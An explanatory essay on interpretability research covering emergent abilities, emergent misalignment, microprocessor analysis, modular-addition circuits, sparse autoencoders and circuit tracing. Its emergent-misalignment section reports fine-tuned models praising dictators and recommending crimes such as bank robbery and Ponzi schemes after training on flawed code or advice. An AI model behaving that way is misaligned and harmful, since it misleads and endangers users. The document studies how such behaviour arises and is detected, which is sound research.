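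Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but said it couldn't be the whole explanation because jumps also appeared in multiple-choice tests, where the answer isn't a long string. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two large collections of exam questions, replacing right-or-wrong scoring with smooth measures such as the probability the model gave to the correct choice. Even these measures stayed flat until the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then began to improve.

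Other thresholds come from the architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smooth measures remove some jumps but not others. Some of the remaining jumps appear when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting weights. The runs split into those that learn the skill and those that don't, with hardly any in between, even though the average over many runs can rise gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training, detected with continuous measurements of the model rather than test scores.

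Three-digit sums are no longer much of a test for models that prove research theorems, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sudden appearance of abilities as contested. The evidence so far suggests that many of the jumps reported in 2022 came from how the models were scored, but that some jumps are real.

Neither finding settles whether an ability is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because Bedau compares a system with its own parts, while Wei and colleagues compare large models with small ones. A model's arithmetic could improve smoothly with size and still be impossible to derive from its weights without running the model. In the retrieval task, the ability appears suddenly, but an argument about layers explains why.

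### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, answered with code that contained security flaws. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Unexpectedly, as well as writing insecure code, the model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

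Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. It had apparently come from what the code implied about whoever would write it for an unsuspecting user, rather than from the code itself.

OpenAI could inspect every weight of GPT-4o, but that access hadn't revealed that training the model on bad code would change what it said about dictators. Other researchers later found the same effect in open models, whose weights anyone can inspect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, called the effect surprising and set out to explain it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

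They first reproduced it with other kinds of bad training data. For example, after learning from incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions and strengthened each one in the original model. Ten of them strongly affected misbehaviour.

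The most powerful feature was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pre-training, including villains. A villainous character makes bad code or bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such examples strengthens that character, including its other habits. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that fits this account, which found that training produces general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour limited to one subject.

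This is the kind of regularity that Wolfram's pockets of reducibility allow for. A short description covers a change in behaviour across many subjects, and experiments on the feature confirm it. The toxic persona feature was also useful as a warning sign, because it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the ordinary tests found no misbehaviour. Training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove almost all of its misbehaviour. But Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy, because they already knew which behaviour they were looking for and could compare two versions of the same model.

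Later studies found similar features elsewhere, but they used different questions and judges, so their rates of misaligned answers aren't directly comparable. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice, and the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model raised the rate to as much as 62%, and weakening one in a misaligned model could lower it to about 1%. Changing randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

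Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of a model responsible for its misalignment. They trained three copies of a small model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports tips. In each copy they ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how strongly each head pushed the model's activity towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine questions, and the remaining misalignment must depend on other parts of the model.

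Nadaf's work suggests that the pattern exists before any bad training. He gave an ordinary model the same text twice, once introducing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in the model's activity. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced them in up to 45.4% of cases. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so misaligned answers may have fallen partly because the model learned very little. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the original contrast at this scale, as his models trained on insecure code misbehaved no more often than those trained on the security-course version.

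It is also unclear where the pattern comes from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. They suspect that either the format or the machine-written phrasing matters. Zhang and colleagues found that human answers from a chemistry forum also caused broad misalignment, which favours the format explanation. The most downvoted answers caused more of it, but even the most popular ones caused some, which a villainous character doesn't obviously explain.

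Zhang and colleagues also tested how much people could have known in advance. Using a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning, they predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well it would behave on that question afterwards. But they had to fit their predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so nobody could have used it before the first such model existed.

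## Has any machine been fully explained from its parts?

The features behind emergent misalignment explain one change in a model's behaviour but leave most of what it does unexplained. People can fully explain some other machines with thousands of parts, such as the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console.

The 6502 reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two stored numbers. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. An arithmetic unit then adds the numbers, and the chip stores the result and reads the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains an eight-bit adder built from one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Most computer science students learn some version of this account.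 But engineers could write it because they had designed the chip, and someone who started from the transistors might not be able to work it out.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated the 6502 as if it were a brain, to test whether standard neuroscience methods would recover the engineers' explanation of how it works. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording used it to run the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

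Neuroscientists learn what brain areas do partly by studying injuries, so Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. The transistors that only one game needed belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". A game can start without a part that its opening instructions happen not to use, so testing a fourth game would probably change which transistors appear to be specific to one game.

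Another common method is to look for neurons that respond most to a particular stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors seemed to respond most to a certain brightness, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting it. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

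The wiring diagram was also misleading. An algorithm that sorts cells by their connections divided the transistors into several types, some of which matched real roles, such as storing a bit. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how it works. Jonas and Kording then tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another, which neuroscientists often take as a sign of influence. They correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong they found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

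Seol (2026) argues from these failures, in *The Giant Hippocampus*, that research on AI models repeats the same mistake, and that if such methods can't explain 3,510 transistors even with complete knowledge of them, they have no hope of explaining a model with 175 billion weights. But people do understand the 6502, so the study shows that certain methods failed, not that the chip can't be explained from its parts. Jonas and Kording say that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, though not with their current approaches. They expect that they would have learned much more from damaging transistors if they had controlled the program, for example by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, or if they had known to look for adders.

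Researchers who study neural networks can easily choose any input, run it as often as they like, and set a unit's activity to an exact value instead of breaking the unit. They can also write down a possible algorithm and compare each of its steps with what the network computes. The simulated chip would have allowed many of these experiments too, but Jonas and Kording limited themselves to the kind that neuroscientists can do on brains. Their results are still a warning about the simplest methods. If removing part of a network stops a behaviour, or a unit responds to a certain topic, that alone doesn't show what that part or unit computes. A trained network also has no designer who could confirm an explanation.

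### How a small transformer adds

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known success with a trained network. The researchers trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, and 150 − 113 = 37, so the answer is 37. Their main network has one attention layer with four heads, followed by a layer of 512 units. It receives the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

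After studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotating around a circle. A circle suits remainders because going all the way round leads back to the start. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. The first weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same with b.
2. The attention layer and the 512 units combine these into the coordinates of the sum:
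   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The last weights give every possible answer c a score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
   This is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

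The sum 100 + 50 with k = 14 can be worked out on a circle with 113 evenly spaced positions, where each number sits at 14 times its value. The number 100 goes to position 1,400, which after 12 full turns is position 44, or 140.2°. The number 50 goes to position 22, or 70.1°. The first formula gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), or about −0.864, which is the cosine of 210.3°. That angle is position 66, which belongs to 37, since 14 × 37 = 518, or four full turns plus 66.

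One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. The table gives the scores of the right answer and two wrong ones, with all five circles weighted equally, although the real network gives them slightly different weights.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
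| 37 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

On the first circle, 45 is next to 37 and scores almost as well. The other circles put the two numbers in different places, so the total score separates them clearly.

The microprocessor example shows that a neat explanation can still be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues tested this one in several ways. If the network uses circles, its weights should contain waves of a few particular frequencies. The first layer of weights contained six frequencies, and later layers used five of them. The formulas for the sum should also match the activity that the last weights read from the 512 units, and they explained 93% to 98% of its variation. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4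 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair.

The researchers also replaced parts of the network with the algorithm, substituting a short formula built from the waves of a single frequency for each of 433 of the 512 units. The network's error rose by 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger. But removing everything except the terms that the algorithm predicts reduced the error by 70%, so what the explanation left out had been making the network slightly worse. None of the chip experiments, including the one that identified "Donkey Kong transistors", produced a description that could replace part of the 6502.

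The explanation also accounted for grokking, in which a network soon gets every training pair right but fails on new pairs until much later, when its accuracy on them jumps to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circular method grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while results on new pairs hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as the training rule, which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers. So an ability that seems to appear suddenly in tests can develop steadily inside a network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, though.

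All this took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with one task, as well as the idea of looking for waves. Multiplication with remainders shows how much depends on the right idea. Earlier researchers had found every frequency in networks trained on it, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to a type of analysis that suits addition, and argues that the network converts multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. With remainders after division by 7, for instance, the powers of 3 go through every number from 1 to 6. Since 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, their product has the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by these exponents left only a few frequencies. A network can therefore look complicated and still have a short description, which is a reason for caution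 about Wolfram's conjecture that trained networks are mostly irreducible.

The circular method also appears outside transformers that read number symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric formulas in an image generator that had learned to add numbers represented by pictures.

### The Clock and the Pizza

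Similar networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, so an explanation of one may not apply to another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found this even for addition, using remainders after division by 59. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both got every sum right, but the researchers concluded that they used different methods. The ordinary one adds angles as in Nanda and colleagues' account, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, while the other uses what they call the Pizza algorithm.

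The Pizza algorithm also starts with two points on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling 2 gives the answer, 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, and doubling 8 gives 16, which is also 4 on a clock. The directions of 2 and 8 are opposite, so both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each such line stands for one answer, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

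This method can't tell apart pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With 59 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the network makes up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

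The weakness also helps tell the two algorithms apart. A Clock network should score an answer by cos(w(a + b − c)), while a Pizza network should multiply this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention strength from one network to the next, the algorithm changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock.

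Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined Zhong and colleagues' networks and hundreds of new ones, studying all the units with the same frequency as a group rather than individually. In networks with ordinary attention, these groups formed the same pizza-like disc as in the networks with fixed attention, and their activity also depended on the distance between a and b. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training, and that both designs use the same algorithm.

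*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the two have in common as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer is in every set. With 113 positions and k = 14, the numbers in a set are about eight apart, which is why 45 scored almost as well as 37.

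Both sides agree that these networks put numbers on circles and combine several circles to find the answer. They disagree about the step in between, and about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms. Measurement alone can't settle the second question. Many other networks remain unexplained. Of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles by a strict test. Some of the rest used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later research.

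### Explanations that shorten a proof

A way to measure the quality of explanations would help with such disputes. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network is accurate. The one-line argument about the threshold unit with 100 inputs is a simple example.

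Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Their method is easy to describe: they give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. If the input is 39, 39, 39 and 40, the 40 gets just over half of the attention. If it is 30, 30, 30 and 40, the 40 gets almost all of it.

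The longest proof runs a network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, and needs no explanation of how the network works. Shorter proofs use an explanation to cover many inputs at once. One uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average to show that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full sequences built from them. An even shorter proof treats all clearly smaller numbers as a group. These shorter proofs assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so the performance they guarantee is never higher than the network's actual performance, but it may be much lower.

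| Proof | What it relies on | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths, and attention as an average | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The above, and attention that grows with the size of the number | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The first step makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The second makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 types of proof and found the same trade-off between length and guaranteed accuracy throughout. Some of the short proofs guaranteed almost nothing, including two with a guaranteed accuracy of just 0.0003%.

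A more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee even when the proof stays the same length. In some of the 151 networks, attention closely matched the explanation, depending almost entirely on the size of the numbers, while in others it deviated a little more. The guarantees tended to be higher for the networks that matched more closely, though Gross and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for weighing an explanation's accuracy against its simplicity, two qualities that usually conflict.

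The gap between 70.2% and 99.92% indicates how much the explanation leaves out. Nobody understands in detail how the networks copy a number, so the proofs still have to multiply out those weights. The weights also have small irregularities with no apparent pattern. These do little harm in practice, but without an explanation for that, a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst way, which makes the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, some true statements about a network's accuracy may have no short proof, even when people understand its main method.

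The approach also needs an exact definition of a correct answer. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for writing a helpful reply.

### One network, thousands of explanations

Most researchers study how a network works without trying to prove anything about its accuracy. Some look for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour, and work out what each unit in it does. Others start with a possible algorithm and look for units that carry out its steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether either approach leads to a single explanation. They used networks so small that a computer could check the possible explanations one by one.

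Their first example is a network that computes XOR with six hidden units, arranged in two layers of three. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They then looked for ways to describe every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with the unit's activity. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

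The three-unit XOR network shows how such ambiguity can arise. Its last unit receives the outputs of an OR unit and a NAND unit, and at least one of these is always 1. Anyone who only watches the network can therefore describe the last unit either as AND or as a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs are equal. The two descriptions differ only for the input 00. A researcher could rule out the second by forcing 00 on the unit and seeing that it outputs 0, but the unit never receives that input when the network runs normally.

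Starting with algorithms, Méloux and colleagues tested the two familiar ones, "at least one but not both" and "x without y, or y without x", by copying activity from one run of the network into another. Suppose an explanation says that certain units compute the "not both" part of the first algorithm, which is false for the input 11. If the explanation is right, copying those units' activity from a run on 11 into a run on 01 should change the output from 1 to 0. An explanation passed only if the network behaved as the algorithm implied for every such swap. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to units that passed, including at least one for each algorithm.

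The problem was worse in larger networks. As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had only one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because fewer units were left over, but the number stopped falling after about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. It's unclear how far this applies to language models, which are too large for such a search.

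Some of these explanations are probably compatible, because a network can contain several routes to the same answer. Zhong and colleagues found that their addition networks run imperfect copies of an algorithm side by side. An explanation that mentions only one route is then true but incomplete. If someone removes that route to stop a behaviour, another may keep it going. Tests that delete the rest of the network are also weak evidence, because a part that can compute XOR alone may contribute little when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules under which an explanation must account for the parts it leaves out, as a proof about the whole network already must. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

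An explanation may not have to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. By that standard, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and change what the network does, and several explanations may meet that standard.

Two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next one. The developer who trained a model to keep a password secret had this problem. She needed to know which explanation was right, so a unique one would have been valuable. For the addition networks, whether the choice of explanation matters depends on what somebody wants to do. Both the Clock and Pizza algorithms predict the right answer to every sum when a network has all its circles. If an engineer removed most of the circles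 to shrink the network, only the Pizza algorithm predicts that errors would be concentrated among pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the remaining circles.

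## What can researchers read inside a large language model today?

Researchers can test an explanation of an addition network on every possible sum, and a computer can go through every way of describing a six-unit network. A large language model has far too many parts for that, and most prompts have no single right answer to check against. Researchers first have to choose which parts of the model to describe. The obvious candidates are its units, called neurons, though in a transformer the name usually covers only the units in the layers between the attention steps. If every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, researchers could label the neurons and then follow the connections between them.

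For several years most researchers thought reading a model's neurons directly was hopeless, so they trained second networks to translate the neurons into something more readable. In October 2026 one of the people who had convinced them of this argued that they had misread the evidence.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, contains a neuron that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and they have found many. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Other neurons are simpler, including one that responds to French. But polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons hard to follow. If the cat and car neuron makes a later neuron respond more strongly,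 researchers can't tell whether that connection concerns cats or cars.

The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to this hypothesis, a feature is a pattern of activity across several neurons, and a network can hold more features than it has neurons because the patterns overlap.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, fits five concepts onto two neurons. The table does the same with five evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a pentagon. To measure how strongly a concept is present, you multiply each neuron's activity by the concept's number for that neuron and add the two results.

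| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading when only "dog" is present | Reading when "dog" and "heart" are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| chess | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| river | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only "dog" is present, neuron A is at 1 and neuron B is at 0. No other concept has a reading above 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies "dog" correctly. When "dog" and "heart" are both present, their patterns partly cancel, and the only concept with a reading above 0.5 is "apple", which isn't present. Half of the ten possible pairs produce this kind of error.

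How much that matters depends on how often the concepts occur together. If they occur independently, each in 1% of inputs, two or more will occur together in about one input in 1,000. If each occurs in half of all inputs, two or more will occur together in 81% of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

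The scheme works much better with more neurons, because they leave more room for directions that hardly overlap. With 1,000 neurons and 100,000 features in random directions, one active feature typically changes the reading of another by about 0.03, up or down. If ten features are active at once, these errors partly cancel and add up to about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 will usually pick out exactly the right ten.

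That shows how a network could store features this way, but polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features to store. "Dog" puts both neurons at 0.7, while "car" puts the first at 0.7 and the second at −0.7. The first neuron responds to both features, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Neither feature affects the other's reading. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

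### Sparse autoencoders

If features are patterns across neurons, researchers need a way to find the patterns. Their standard tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes the activity at one place in the model, a list of numbers x, and performs two steps:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

In the first step, the encoder turns x into a longer list f, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In the second, the decoder multiplies each feature's number by that feature's pattern and adds everything up, which gives x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity small over many examples:

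‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. The rest penalizes the total activity of the features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. All the patterns have the same fixed length, so training can't avoid the penalty by making the patterns larger and the numbers in f smaller.

In the pentagon example, the activity for "apple" equals 1.62 times the pattern for "dog" plus 1.62 times the pattern for "heart". Both descriptions reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is λ for "apple" and 3.24λ for the combination, so training favours "apple". This is the right choice if features rarely occur together. But if the text actually contained a strong "dog" and a strong "heart", the autoencoder would still find "apple".

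After training, a person or a language model names each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. Researchers can then test whether the feature affects what the model writes. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and when they strengthened it, Claude mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. The toxic persona feature that OpenAI's researchers linked to emergent misalignment also came from a sparse autoencoder.

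The penalty makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features. If a feature is present at strength 1, and no other feature is, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder understates the feature by 10%. Newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Other faults are harder to repair. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger one may split a feature for dogs into features for particular breeds, so the list of features partly reflects that choice. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that teams who mapped the same model got different results. Features were also vaguer than their labels. One labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical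 connection to the label. When researchers used features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the features did about as well on the usual automatic tests of readability as features from trained models. One possible reason is that the text supplies the structure. A random network transforms the word "Paris" in much the same way every time, so an autoencoder can find a pattern for "Paris" in the network's activity. Some features in trained models clearly came from what the model had learned, but overall scores often couldn't show whether an autoencoder had found any of these. A readable feature may therefore describe the text that goes into a model and reveal little about what the model does with it. Readable features aren't evidence for superposition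 either, since, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, the method can find them even where there is no superposition.

### Tracing how a model wrote a rhyme

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for this called circuit tracing. Its researchers first train a substitute for the model's neuron layers, which is made of sparse features and has to produce the same output from the same input. For a single prompt, they record which features are active on each token and calculate how much each one adds to later features and to the final answer. They draw the result as a graph and keep only the most influential connections. Then they change some of these features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph implies.

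In one case, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Claude answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Because Claude produces one token at a time, the researchers had expected nothing in the network to favour a rhyme until the end of the line. According to TIME, they were surprised to find that words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit", were already active at the break between the lines.

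When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The second result is good evidence that activity at the line break helps determine how the line ends, because nothing in the prompt leads to "green".

Circuit tracing doesn't usually work this well. Anthropic's researchers wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are successes. Even successful graphs include error terms that nobody can interpret, because the substitute doesn't reproduce the model's layers exactly. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. Because each graph covers one prompt, the rabbit case doesn't show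 how often Claude plans its rhymes.

### What do a cat and a car have in common?

Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are both based on the assumption that neurons are the wrong parts to read. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat and car neuron famous.

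Cammarata had looked at the pictures that activate this neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might all show. He then saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

This description implies more than "cats and cars" does, so people can test it on other pictures. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. A dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

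Tests like these are necessary because people can find a link between almost any set of objects. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin. The list looks random until someone notices that Italy produces them all. But a determined reader could probably find a link in a truly random list too. The V shape also fits pool tables and bullet trains, which is better evidence for it because nobody would have expected a neuron for cats and cars to respond to them.

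Cammarata offers a general explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, for why neurons detect such odd assortments of things. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it combined two unrelated things.

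Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to seemingly random strings in web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. Until then, he had thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture.

Superposition and recursive generalization both lead one neuron to represent several things. In superposition, a network can combine things because they rarely occur together, so a researcher learns almost nothing from the combination. Recursive generalization combines things because they are related, so a researcher who works out how they are related has learned what the neuron does.

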